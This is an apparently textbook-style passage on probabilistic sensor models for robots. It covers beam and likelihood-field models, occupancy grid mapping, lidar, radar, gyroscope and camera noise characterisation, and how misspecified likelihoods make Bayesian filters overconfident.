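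They fitted both models to office data from Thrun and colleagues and measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The new model averaged 0.48 and the old one 0.65. In a second experiment, they mounted a laser scanner on an industrial robot arm while between one and eight people walked around it. With maximum-likelihood fitting for both models, the new model averaged 1.79 and the old one 1.97, and the number of people made little difference.

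These comparisons favor the new model, but the way they were done weakens the evidence. De Laet and colleagues measured the mismatch on the same readings they used for fitting. They centered the Gaussian on the most common reading, so the test could not reveal a constant bias. They also fitted the old model with the book's procedure, and part of its larger mismatch may come from the missing weights. In the robot experiment, a safety rule kept people at least 1 m from the arm, which contradicts the assumption that objects can be anywhere along the beam.

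That last conflict is easy to spot because the assumption is written down. Someone defending the model to an assessor could count the people who cross the beam and record where they stand, without fitting a curve. However, no version of the mixture works well under constant crowding. De Laet and colleagues cite earlier work on robot localization that found such models reliable with occasional blockages but inadequate when more than half of the readings are corrupted.

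### The likelihood field

In a room full of chairs and tables, the beam model can give the same reading very different probabilities for nearly identical states, because a slight turn of the robot can move a beam from a chair leg to the far wall. A particle filter may then have no particle close enough to the true position to get a high probability. The model is also slow, since the computer must repeat ray casting for every beam and every candidate position.

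Thrun and colleagues offer the likelihood field as an alternative. It takes the point where the beam appears to have ended, places it on the map and finds the distance d from there to the nearest mapped object. The score is

w_hit exp(−d²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) + w_rand/z_max.

The algorithm skips readings at maximum range. The computer can prepare a table of d for every place on the map in advance, and the score changes smoothly as the robot moves.

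Thrun and colleagues write that this model "lacks a plausible physical explanation", but report that it works well in practice. It does not account for people. It also does not account for obstacles in the beam's path, so a reading that ends at a wall in the next room scores as well as one that ends at the wall the robot is facing. An extended version gives every reading the same score in unexplored areas.

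The beam model predicts how often each reading should occur, and one can check this against a histogram of readings. It's hard to say what would count as a test of the likelihood field, because its scores need not add up to one over all possible readings. Suppose a beam runs along a wall at a distance of 5 cm. With the numbers from the example, every reading from 0 to 5 m scores about 3.9, so the total is about 19 instead of 1. The likelihood field therefore favors positions whose beams graze a wall, whatever the sensor returns.

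Rescaling the scores for each beam to add up to one would give a testable density. That density would have a peak near every object along the beam, including objects behind a solid wall, so a few minutes of laser data would refute it.

Engineers can then test only the output of the whole filter. They can record the robot's true path with an outside tracking system and check whether the filter's errors match its estimated uncertainty. This is useful, but it tests the sensor model, the transition model and the map together, and only in one building. The main attraction of a forward model was that engineers could test it separately.

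### Occupancy grids and the inverse model

So far we have assumed that the map is known. When a robot builds the map itself, the map becomes part of the unknown state. The occupancy grid, which Alberto Elfes developed in the 1980s, divides space into cells that are either occupied or free. A grid of 10,000 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible maps, too many to give each one a probability. The standard algorithm therefore keeps one probability of being occupied for each cell and updates each cell separately.

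It stores the logarithm of the odds, l = log(p/(1 − p)), and updates it with each reading that covers the cell:

l_new = l_old + log[p(m|z, x) / (1 − p(m|z, x))] − l₀

Here m means that the cell is occupied, x is the robot's known position, and l₀ is the log-odds of the prior. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, as in the example of the two obstacle alarms.

The term p(m|z, x) is an inverse sensor model. A typical model gives cells near the measured range a high probability of being occupied, cells in front of it a low one, and cells behind it the prior, since the beam never reached them. If these values are 0.7, 0.35 and 0.5, two readings that end in a cell raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.84. A third that passes through the cell lowers it to 0.75. Engineers usually choose such values by hand.

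Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, derives a cell's occupancy probability from a forward model by summing over every possible arrangement of the other cells, each weighted by its prior probability. For a perfect sensor, the result is 0 in front of the reading, 1 at the reading and 1/2 behind it. In most of his experiments, the forward model multiplied Gaussian noise by the probability of detecting an object. Both varied with distance, and he obtained them from laboratory calibration.

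Thrun and colleagues instead train a neural network as the inverse model. To make each training example, a program draws a map from a collection, picks a position in it, simulates a reading with the forward model and records whether a given cell is occupied. In their tests on real sonar scans, the network gave appropriately little weight to a single faulty short reading. But it also learns from the collection how cluttered buildings usually are, so a warehouse may need a different network from an office, even with the same sonar.

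### Why an open door can disappear from the map

Elfes justified updating each cell separately by arguing that the states of different cells generally don't cause one another, and that the resulting maps were good enough for robots. This leaves out the effect of the readings, since a reading that covers several cells makes their states dependent even if they were independent beforehand.

Thrun and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated robot driving past an open door with noise-free sonar. Some pulses go through the opening and others reflect off the door post. Because the sonar cone is wide, a reading from the post could have come from anywhere along an arc that includes part of the opening. The standard algorithm raises the occupancy probability of every cell on that arc, so the map shows a wall with no door.

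For example, suppose the arc covers four cells, each with a prior of 0.5, and the reading shows that at least one is occupied. Of the 16 possible arrangements, 15 remain, and any given cell is occupied in 8 of them, so its probability of being occupied is 0.53. If the robot stands still and receives the same reading ten times, the correct probability is still 0.53, because the repeats rule out no more arrangements. The standard algorithm multiplies the odds by 8/7 each time, which gives 0.79 after ten readings and 0.94 after twenty. If the echo comes from a door post in one of the cells, the algorithm gives the same high probability to the other three, which are open doorway.

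The algorithm also loses information that could show a cell is occupied. Suppose other readings show that three of the four cells are free. The fourth must then be occupied, but the standard algorithm leaves its probability of occupancy at 0.53 because it has not kept the link between the four cells.

In a real map, readings through the opening pull the probabilities back down. The result depends on how many readings of each kind the robot collected, and therefore on its route. Improving the sonar's noise figures wouldn't help, since the simulated sensor was already perfect.

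### Mapping with the forward model

The obvious repair is to ask which map as a whole best explains all the readings. Thrun and colleagues search for the map that maximizes

Σ log p(z_t|x_t, m) + l₀ × (number of occupied cells),

where m now stands for the whole map and the sum runs over all readings. The search starts with an empty map and switches single cells between free and occupied whenever the switch increases the total. A reading from the door post needs only one occupied cell in its cone, so the opening can stay free. On the simulated data, this method recovered the door and also produced flatter walls.

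However, the robot must keep all its readings, and the method can't update the map as new ones arrive. It also returns a single map with no probabilities. Thrun and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty by checking how much the total drops when one cell is switched, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident. Such a map is of little use to a planner that must keep the chance of a collision below a limit.

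Agha-mohammadi, Heiden and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence-rich grid mapping*, address both problems. Each cell stores a whole distribution over its occupancy, so a cell that is probably free after one noisy reading differs from one that is almost certainly free after fifty. The inverse model disappears. For each reading, the algorithm uses the forward model to calculate which cell probably caused it:

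P(cell c caused z) ∝ p(z|c) × m̂_c × Π(1 − m̂_j)

Here m̂ is a cell's estimated occupancy, and the product runs over all the cells between the sensor and c. A cell can cause the reading only if it reflects the beam and every cell in front of it lets the beam through. Suppose three cells in a row each have an estimated occupancy of 0.5, and the reading fits the middle one five times as well as either neighbor. Ignoring the chance that the beam passes all three, the probabilities that the near, middle and far cells caused the reading are 27%, 67% and 7%. The near cell is a more likely cause than the far one because the beam reaches it first. The algorithm then updates every cell on the ray with these probabilities.

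Agha-mohammadi and colleagues measured overconfidence by adding up how far the actual error in each cell exceeded twice the reported standard deviation, if it did. A lower total means less overconfidence.

| Data | Standard log-odds grid | Confidence-rich grid |
|---|---|---|
| albert-b, laser scans from a robot | 985 | 716 |
| ICL-NUIM, computer-generated depth images of a living room | 2,871 | 1,308 |
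| EuRoC, stereo camera on a drone | 646 | 435 |
| USC, infrared stereo camera on a drone | 6,344 | 1,196 |

In the USC data, the camera was imperfectly calibrated, so a thin stand holding up a mannequin appeared in two places. The standard map showed the stand in both places with high confidence. The confidence-rich map spread it over a larger region with much lower confidence, which would let a planner keep its paths away from the stand.

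The paper mentions improvements in consistency of up to two orders of magnitude, but the factors in the table run from 1.4 to 5.3. The "true" map for albert-b was a log-odds map made from all the data, so that row partly measures agreement with the method being criticized. An algorithm could also score well on this measure by reporting huge uncertainty everywhere. Agha-mohammadi and colleagues checked for this in a simulation, where the correlation between reported standard deviations and actual errors was 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the standard grid. When the sensor noise was three times the width of a cell, the standard grid had a slightly smaller average error, but its confidence was still less reliable.

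Computing time was modestly higher in the simulation, at 18 milliseconds against 15, and about three times higher on albert-b. The algorithm only partly fixes the problem, because it tracks the links between cells within a single reading and then goes back to storing each cell separately.

### Lidar and radar models today

*Occupancy Planar Patch* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same components to reconstruct buildings from lidar scans as a set of flat patches. The method calculates where each beam should meet each candidate patch and uses a Gaussian around that expected range as the likelihood. An extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations, updates the position and tilt of each patch. The edges of each patch come from a log-odds field in which evidence adds up as in an occupancy grid.

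Their Gaussian doesn't have a fixed width. If θ is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface, and r is the range, the variance is

σ_r² + σ_rough² + σ_plane² + (σ_o/cos θ)² + (σ_d r tan θ)².

The terms stand for the lidar's own range noise, the roughness of the surface, the uncertainty about the patch, and errors in the sensor's position and direction. For a wall 20 m away, a direction error of 0.1° hardly matters if the beam strikes head-on. At 60° from head-on, it adds about 6 cm of range error, twice the range noise of the lidar in the earlier examples. A model with one σ for every beam would therefore be badly wrong in one of these cases, even though the lidar is the same in both.

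When no existing patch fits a reading well, the system allows that the reading may come from a new surface, whereas the beam model would attribute it to an unexpected object. Wang and colleagues also deliberately depart from Bayes' rule by raising each beam's patch-assignment probabilities to a power greater than one. This makes the assignments more certain than the evidence warrants, so that a wall ends up as one patch instead of many. In tests on six recorded sequences, their maps had the highest precision and lowest reconstruction error of the methods compared, and computing the geometry took 81 milliseconds per frame on one representative sequence.

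The system achieves this precision by adding a surface only when the evidence for it is strong. That suits an architect who wants a clean model of a facade. A vehicle that used such a map for braking would need surfaces added on weaker evidence, because missing a real surface is more dangerous than adding a false one.

Radar needs a different forward model because it measures echo strength at every range instead of returning a single distance. The processing software usually reports an object wherever the echo stands out from the surrounding noise. The model then consists of a detection probability and a false-alarm probability for each range, like the obstacle detector's 95% and 2%. Radar beams are also far wider than laser beams, so they share sonar's trouble with doorways. Smooth metal reflects them like a mirror, so a guardrail can produce a ghost vehicle where the road is empty. The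 uniform random component of the beam model treats such ghosts as scattered, independent errors, but a guardrail's ghost can persist at nearly the same place over many readings.

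## Measuring sensor noise independently

A beam model fitted to office data mixes the sensor's errors with those of the map and the robot's estimated position. An engineer can isolate the sensor's errors by testing it alone against a much more accurate reference. Metrologists, who study measurement, follow international rules for such tests.

### Uncertainty budgets and traceable references

The rules for evaluating measurement uncertainty are in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), maintained by a joint committee of eight international organizations (JCGM). Its core document is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Type A evaluation estimates an uncertainty from the statistics of repeated readings, and Type B uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate. GUM-6, the part on measurement models, appears in the *Guide to the expression of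 uncertainty in measurement* (2020) from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

In the basic scheme, a formula computes the wanted quantity from everything known to affect it. An uncertainty budget lists the uncertainty of each input, and if the inputs are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, in a test of how much cadmium a ceramic dish releases into acid, the relative uncertainties are 6.9% for the measured concentration, 6% for the effect of temperature, 3.3% for the dish's surface area and less than 1% for everything else, which gives 9.7% overall. The laboratory can't predict the temperature effect in a particular test, so it uses a correction factor of 1, which leaves the result unchanged. If it had forgotten about temperature, it would have reported the same result with an uncertainty of 7.7%, making the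 measurement look more precise than it was.

A budget also gives the wrong uncertainty if it treats inputs that share an error as independent. In an OIML example, ten resistors are calibrated against one standard that is uncertain by 0.1 ohm and then connected in series. Treating their errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance, but the correct value is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten the same way.

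The guide calls it "scientifically unsound" to leave a known bias uncorrected and state a larger uncertainty instead. Engineers do something similar when they raise R in a Kalman filter to cover a bias, but the filter treats R as noise that averages out over many readings, and a bias doesn't.

A formula that computes a result from readings works in the opposite direction from p(z|x). The guide's closest equivalent to a sensor model is the observation equation, which treats each reading as a random variable whose distribution depends on the true value. In the simplest case, each of five readings of an electric current is the true current plus an independent Gaussian error.

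Estimating those errors without bias requires a true value from a source other than the sensor. A reference is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, connects it to a recognized standard. For example, the maker of the Velodyne VLP-16 lidar calibrates its brightness readings against a target that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calibrated. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) checked those readings in a laboratory, at various distances and angles, with a panel of four strips that reflect 4.3%, 20%, 53% and 90% of the light.

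### Allan variance for gyroscopes and accelerometers

A gyroscope measures how fast it is turning, and an accelerometer measures acceleration. A navigation computer adds up their readings to track heading and speed, so it also adds up their errors. White noise, which is independent from one reading to the next, partly cancels in the sum, but a slowly wandering bias accumulates. The Allan variance can distinguish white noise from a wandering bias, unlike a single standard deviation. David Allan originally developed it to test precision oscillators.

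The test needs no expensive reference, because a gyroscope that is bolted down turns only with the Earth. According to VectorNav, a maker of inertial sensors, engineers keep the sensor still in a chamber at constant temperature and typically record its output for several hours. The computation has four steps:

1. Choose an averaging time τ and cut the record into consecutive blocks of that length.
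2. Average the readings in each block, which gives a series ȳ₁, ȳ₂, ȳ₃ and so on.
3. Subtract each average from the next one, square the differences and take half their mean: σ²(τ) = ½ × mean of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)².
4. Repeat for many values of τ and plot σ against τ, with both axes logarithmic.

The factor of one half appears because the difference of two independent averages has twice the variance of a single average. Any constant offset, including the Earth's rotation, cancels in the subtraction. MathWorks' *Inertial Sensor Noise Analysis Using Allan Variance* models a gyroscope's output as the true rotation plus three kinds of error, each of which dominates a different part of the plot.

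| Slope | Error | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | White noise (angle random walk) | Averaging n independent readings divides the noise by √n |
| 0 | Bias instability | The bias flickers, and longer averaging no longer helps |
| +1/2 | Rate random walk | The bias drifts away in random steps |

Inertial Sense, another manufacturer, lists an angle random walk of 0.10°/√h and a bias instability of 1.5°/h at 25 °C for the gyroscopes in one of its units. The white-noise part of the curve is 0.10/√τ, with τ in hours, which gives 6°/h at one second and 1°/h at 36 seconds. The company calculates bias instability by dividing the lowest value on the curve by 0.664, so that value is 1.0°/h. White noise alone is above 1.0°/h before 36 seconds, so the curve can't reach its minimum any earlier.

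The standard deviation of a single reading's noise is the noise density multiplied by the square root of the sampling rate. Here 0.10°/√h is 0.0017°/√s, so at 100 readings a second the standard deviation is 0.017°/s. If this were the only error, the heading would be uncertain by 0.10° after an hour without outside correction. A bias that is off by 1°/h would add a full degree. A filter that models only the white noise would underestimate the heading error by about a factor of ten, so designers usually include the bias in the state and let it drift.

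The right-hand end of the plot is much less certain than the left. A six-hour record contains 600 blocks of 36 seconds but only six blocks of an hour, so the one-hour value comes from five differences and is uncertain by about 30%. *Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data* (2023) notes that the standard method also relies on a person to judge where the curve is straight. It argues for estimates that err on the side of too much noise, because a close fit alone is not enough for a filter.

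A stationary test also can't reveal errors that appear only in motion. If a gyroscope overstates every turn by 1%, finding that error takes a turntable with a known speed.

### Photon transfer for cameras

The European Machine Vision Association's *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (2021), known as EMVA 1288, sets out the equivalent procedure for cameras. In its linear model, photons strike a pixel and release electrons, and the electronics convert each electron into K steps of the digital output. The number of electrons follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore has a noise of √10,000, or 100 electrons, 1% of the signal. At an average of 100 electrons, the noise is 10 electrons, or 10% of the signal. This shot noise comes from the light itself, so better electronics can't remove it.

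The electronics add a constant dark noise with variance σ_d², and rounding to whole steps adds 1/12. The variance of the output is

σ_y² = K²σ_d² + 1/12 + K(μ_y − μ_dark),

where μ_y is the mean output and μ_dark is the mean output in darkness. Plotted against the mean signal, the variance is a straight line with slope K. This lets a tester find out how many electrons lie behind each output step without counting any. Brighter light raises the mean in proportion to K and the variance in proportion to K², so their ratio is K.

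The standard specifies how to measure the line:

1. Light the bare sensor evenly, without a lens, using light of a narrow range of wavelengths.
2. Set at least 50 brightness levels between darkness and saturation, and take two images at each.
3. Average all the pixels to get the mean. For the variance, subtract one image from the other and halve the variance of the difference. As in the Allan variance, this removes whatever stays constant, here the fixed differences between pixels.
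4. Fit a straight line to the points from 0 to 70% of saturation.

With a million pixels, two images give the variance to within about 0.14%. The absolute amount of light is less certain, because the reference photodiode is accurate only to 3–5%. This uncertainty affects the measured fraction of photons that release an electron, but not K.

The standard includes a simulated camera with K = 0.1 and a dark noise of 30 electrons. At 10,000 electrons, its output is 1,000 steps above dark with a noise of 10.4 steps, almost all of it shot noise. At 100 electrons, the output is 10 steps above dark with a noise of 3.2 steps, mostly from the electronics. A sensor model with one noise level for every pixel could not represent this threefold difference between the bright and dark parts of the same image.

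According to the standard, the computed parameters are meaningless if a camera doesn't fit the linear model. Denoising, sharpening and color interpolation all violate the model's assumptions, and many cameras apply them before outputting the image. Jähne writes in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that the simple model is no longer enough for a growing number of cameras, so the 2021 release added a more general procedure.

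### What lidar tests have found

The strength of a lidar's echo depends mainly on the distance R to the target, its reflectivity ρ and the angle θ between the beam and the surface normal. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) models maximum range from these quantities and the sunlight on the target. For a matte surface that fills the beam, in clear air, the echo is proportional to ρ cos θ / R². A surface that reflects 4.3% at 20 m therefore returns as much light as one that reflects 90% at 91 m, and tilting either by 60° from head-on halves its echo. In tests on a shiny model satellite 30 m away, *Online Reference Template Adaptation for Robust LiDAR-Based Pose Tracking of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) found that echoes weakened and more returns went missing as the angle grew.

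*Tiny Lidars for Manipulator Self-Awareness* (Caroleo, Albini et al., 2025) tests a sensor that weighs about a gram and costs £6.50. A robot arm moved three sensors to distances of 20 to 800 mm from a flat white board and took 100 readings at each position. From 100 mm upwards, the standard deviation was 0.6% of the distance, but at 20 mm it was 40%. The sensors also had a bias that was not in the datasheet. The true distance was 0.963 times the reading minus 18.15 mm, so a reading of 200 mm meant a distance of 174 mm. At that distance the bias is about twenty times the random noise.

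They then used the measured noise and corrections in a particle filter to locate a crate. The filter's position error was about 2 cm smaller on average than with the datasheet's figures or with no noise model. For a statue of a deer, all three methods did about equally well. They had averaged the sensor's 64 beams before computing the noise, so their figure doesn't apply to a single beam. They also kept the lighting, temperature and surface the same throughout.

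Tests at longer range find biases too. *Vibration Error Compensation of LiDAR Imaging with the Aiding of INS* (2026) describes a calibration with reflective targets at surveyed distances of 5, 10, 20 and 30 m, with 300 observations at each. The measured range was off by 1.2 cm and the beam's elevation by 0.28°. The elevation error matters more because it moves a point by about 15 cm at 30 m. Correction reduced these errors to below 0.6 cm and 0.06°.

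A bias can differ between two copies of the same product. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, mounted six lidars of one model on six identical rigs, each with a camera. They estimated each lidar's position relative to its camera in the usual way, by finding where the lidar's points line up with the camera image. Precisely machined parts gave the true position, and along the camera's line of sight the estimates were off by −11.6 mm for one lidar and +2.3 mm for another. Small errors in the angles of the laser beams caused these offsets. The fitting procedure had compensated for the angle errors by shifting the lidar's estimated position, so the lidar and camera agreed well and both appeared accurate. Correcting each unit's angles reduced the average error from 7.57 to 3.04 mm, and when the researchers swapped two lidars between rigs, the corrections moved with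 the lidars. Caroleo and colleagues saw no such differences among their three sensors, so a developer can't assume either result for a new product.

Neither experiment shows how temperature affects the sensors. Lee and colleagues let the sensors warm up for at least an hour before each recording, but a car may start in freezing weather with its sensors still cold. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites work on how stable the geometry of solid-state lidars remains as the temperature changes and the sensors age.

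Rain and fog are difficult to reproduce. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* (2023) cites road measurements in which fog and snow cut a lidar's detection distance by 25%, but the testers had no accurate record of visibility or snowfall. It also cites a simulation in which rain of 45 mm/h shortened recognition distance by about 30% and removed 45% of the points. Artificial rain allows more control, though less than its settings suggest. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that nominal rates of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h at one outdoor facility were actually about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h, and that lidar readings depend on the drop size and distribution of the rain as well as its rate. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) therefore provides drop sizes, wind and visibility along with data from two types of lidar. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous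 Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (2026) warns that artificial weather often doesn't match real weather, and that tests using it may leave out the accompanying mud and slush.

### The instrument and its surroundings

All these tests fix the conditions and then measure the noise. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) instead started with recordings from two stationary lidars and compared the readings of single beams that hit different things. In an Oxford courtyard, 30 readings of a wall had a standard deviation of 2 cm, while 30 readings of a tree spread over about a meter. A beam aimed at a window returned from the glass in only about three of 30 readings, and the rest came from inside the room. The researcher held this lidar by hand, so small movements may explain part of the spread, but a lidar on a parked van gave similar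 results. It measured a road sign to within 0.8 cm, but its readings along a single direction into a tree were up to 2 m apart.

The lidar wasn't faulty in any of these cases, since the beam did hit a leaf, a branch or a sofa. Under OIML's guide, metrologists should define the quantity they measure well enough for it to have a single value, but "the distance to the tree" doesn't have one.

A filter needs p(z|x), and its state x rarely includes the leaves. If c stands for the local conditions, such as the surface, the angle, the rain and any unmapped object in the way, then

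p(z|x) = Σ p(z|x, c) p(c|x),

where the sum runs over all conditions. A laboratory can measure p(z|x, c) for one condition after another. The weights p(c|x) are the frequencies of those conditions wherever the system operates, and no test of the instrument can supply them.

Suppose a lidar misses dark, wet surfaces on 5% of pulses and all other surfaces on 0.01%. If 2% of obstacles are dark and wet, its overall miss rate is 0.11%. In a city where 10% of obstacles are dark and wet, the same lidar has a miss rate of 0.51%.

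Even the correct average miss rate can produce errors in a filter that treats readings as independent. With a miss rate of 0.11%, the filter assigns three misses in a row a probability of about one in 800 million. But a dark, wet car stays dark and wet, so the actual probability is 0.02 × 0.05³, or one in 400,000. Including the car's surface in the state would solve this, though the filter would still need a prior for it.

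Measuring p(z|x) directly on the road includes the right mixture of conditions automatically, but the result holds only for that road and season, and the developer would have to repeat the measurements after any change to the sensor or the route. With separate measurements, a new city requires only a new survey of surfaces and weather. This works only if c includes every condition that matters, and nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Proving safety under every listed condition, as one would for every model in a set of sensor models, would avoid the need to weight the conditions, but the vehicle would then have to drive as though every obstacle were dark and wet.

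### Ageing and recalibration

A calibration describes the sensor on the day of the test. The guide's example of drift is a 200-ohm resistor that a national laboratory recalibrated about every six months. Over 15 years it drifted by 0.78 parts per million, about 30 times the uncertainty of one calibration. The drift was so steady that a straight line through 20 calibrations predicted the value six months ahead with an uncertainty of 0.012 parts per million.

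Such a prediction needs a long history, which a new lidar model doesn't have. Lee and colleagues collected their data on five days within three weeks. EMVA asks laboratories to recalibrate the reference photodiode at least every two years, even though laboratory conditions are gentler than those on a vehicle. A developer could recalibrate vehicles at every service and estimate the drift from the changes between visits, but if a knock shifted a sensor the next day, it would go unnoticed until the following visit unless the filter's innovations revealed it.

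### How far into the tails a test can see

If n independent readings contain no large error, we can rule out only rates of large error above about 3/n. The same limit applies to the trials that a safety guarantee would need.

| Test | Readings per condition | Error rate it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rife and Li, one beam in the courtyard | 30 | 10% |
| Caroleo and colleagues, one position | 100 | 3% |
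| *Vibration Error Compensation of LiDAR Imaging with the Aiding of INS*, one distance | 300 | 1% |

These tests are large enough to estimate a standard deviation, but none of them aimed to measure rare errors. Suppose, as before, that one pulse in a thousand misses the obstacle. A test of 100 readings would then include no misses about 90% of the time, in which case a Gaussian would fit the data very well.

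More readings help reveal rare errors only if they are independent and unfiltered. Lee and colleagues analyzed about 90 million returns, which could reveal errors as rare as 3 in 100 million if they met both conditions. But the returns came from six units and one kind of target, and the researchers had already selected the valid ones. The calibration with surveyed targets also discarded as an outlier any point whose distance from its neighbors was too far above average. This is sensible when estimating a bias, but the discarded points are the most important data for a safety case.

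The shape of the distribution beyond the range of the measurements has to come from another source. The guide advises against extending a purely empirical curve past that range, but allows it with caution for a curve derived from theory. Shot noise follows the Poisson distribution, so an engineer can calculate that a pixel with a mean of 10,000 electrons will collect fewer than 9,500 only a few times in ten million exposures. There is no comparable law for a lidar beam that enters a tree. Defective pixels don't follow the Poisson distribution either, so testers following EMVA 1288 plot the pixels on a logarithmic scale, where even one outlier is visible.

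## What a wrong likelihood does to the estimate

Any sensor model used in practice is wrong to some degree, but Bayes' rule multiplies in each likelihood as if the model were exact. This can make both the estimate and its stated uncertainty inaccurate.

### Where the posterior settles

Suppose the true state stays fixed while the real sensor produces n independent readings from a distribution q(z). The model assigns each candidate state x a distribution p(z|x), and none of these has to equal q. The log-likelihood of x is the sum of log p(z|x) over the readings. Its average per reading approaches the expected value under q, which lecture notes in Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) rewrite as

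E[log p(z|x)] = E[log q(z)] − D(q‖p_x), where D(q‖p_x) = Σ q(z) log[q(z)/p(z|x)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which De Laet and colleagues also used for beam models. The first term is the same for every state, so with enough data the most likely state is the one with the smallest divergence. The notes cite a 1982 paper by Halbert White for the exact conditions. The posterior usually settles on the same state, because the likelihood's influence grows with n while the prior stays fixed. The odds of state a over state b change by a factor of roughly exp(n[D_b − D_a]).

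The state with the smallest divergence is the one whose predicted readings best match the real ones, and it can be far from the true state. Suppose the obstacle detector has a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and glare on an empty road triggers an alarm at every reading. The divergence is log(1/0.95), or 0.05, for "obstacle" and log(1/0.02), or 3.91, for "clear". Each alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an obstacle by e^3.86, or 47.5, and the filter soon becomes nearly certain of an obstacle that isn't there.

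Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when several states tie for the best fit, the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. For example, suppose a robot's map allows a wall at 3 m or 3.5 m, the real wall is at 3.25 m, and the noise is 5 cm. Each reading changes the log-odds between the two positions by about 10 in a random direction, so the average change is zero. After 100 readings the log-odds are typically about 100 from zero, so the filter is practically certain of one position, and noise alone determines which.

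### How confident the posterior becomes

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the width of the posterior. For a smooth model with one best-fitting value, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate with variance 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the divergence at its minimum. The estimate itself varies around the best-fitting value with variance S/(nV²), known as the sandwich formula, where S is the variance of the derivative of log p(z|x). If the model is right, S equals V and the two variances agree.

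Their example is a Gaussian model with the wrong noise level. If the noise is set to 3 cm in the model but the sensor has 6 cm, the posterior is half as wide as it should be, and a 95% interval contains the best-fitting value only 67% of the time. If the sensor has only 1.5 cm of noise, the interval contains that value 99.99% of the time. A wrong model can therefore make a filter either overconfident or too cautious. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reports the same for models with several layers of unknowns.

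The sandwich formula repairs a wrong noise level, because engineers can estimate S from the scatter of the readings. It doesn't help when the readings share an error. Suppose a lidar takes 100 readings of a wall. Each has 3 cm of independent noise, and all of them share one error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, perhaps from the wall's surface or the sensor's temperature. A filter that models only the independent noise reports

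3/√100 = 0.3 cm.

The true standard deviation of its estimate is

√(3²/100 + 1²) = 1.04 cm,

about 3.5 times larger. A 95% interval contains the true distance only 43% of the time. With 10,000 readings the filter reports 0.03 cm, the true figure is still 1.00 cm, and the interval succeeds 5% of the time.

The scatter of the readings doesn't reveal the problem. If the shared error is +1 cm, the readings follow exactly the distribution the model predicts for a wall 1 cm farther away. The divergence at that distance is zero, and the sandwich formula also gives 0.3 cm. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) defines an interval as well calibrated if it contains the best-fitting value at the stated rate. The lidar's interval meets this definition exactly, but the best-fitting value is the true distance plus the shared error.

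Repeated detections behave the same way. Suppose about half of the detector's false alarms come from lasting glare, which is present in 1% of clear scenes, and the rest occur at random. The prior probability of an obstacle is again 1%.

| Alarms in a row | Probability of an obstacle if all errors were independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.46 |

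The second alarm mostly rules out a random false alarm. Further alarms can't distinguish an obstacle from glare, and the probability of an obstacle falls slightly because the sensor would occasionally miss a real one.

### Common causes of shared errors

The best-known case is treating neighboring laser beams as independent. De Laet and colleagues observe that beam models often produce overly peaked likelihoods because of this assumption, and slides from the University of Washington (2024) label it "Overconfident!". Two beams separated by a small angle often hit the same object, so an error in that object's mapped position affects both. Petersen, who teaches robotics at Cornell University, notes that the assumption can fail but makes the computation much more tractable.

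Map errors also persist over time. If a map places a wall 5 cm from its true position, a robot that measures its own position from that wall will be 5 cm off however many readings it takes. In the chapter *Robot Perception*, Thrun and colleagues list ignoring map uncertainty as one drawback of the likelihood field.

A surface's curvature and absorption also affect every reading of it. De Laet and colleagues note that these properties are hard to estimate reliably in unstructured environments, so modelers usually leave them out.

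Even a model that allows for unexpected objects can fail if one of those objects stays still. In the earlier example, a person stood at 1.5 m in front of a wall at either 3 m or 3.5 m, and the beam model favored the nearer wall by a factor of only 1.047 per reading. If the person stands there for ten seconds while the sensor takes 10 readings a second, the factor becomes 1.047¹⁰⁰, or about 99. The filter then assigns nearly all the probability to the nearer wall, although the person blocked every beam. The correct factor is still about 1.047, because all 100 readings come from the same person standing in the same place.

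### Thin tails and the cost of thick ones

An independent error can also distort the estimate if the model gives it almost no probability. A Gaussian filter with equal weights averages its readings, so one pulse that returns from 5 m behind the obstacle moves the average of 100 readings by 5 cm. The reported uncertainty is still 0.3 cm, so the estimate is off by about 17 standard deviations. If one pulse in a thousand does this, about 10% of batches of 100 contain such an error.

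A heavy-tailed likelihood limits the effect of a stray reading. If the model gives 99% of the weight to the Gaussian and 1% to a uniform distribution over a 100 m range, a reading more than about 15 cm from the estimate is more likely to be a stray than a hit, and at 20 cm it has practically no influence. With one such stray among the 100 readings, the estimate is almost the same as the other 99 would give.

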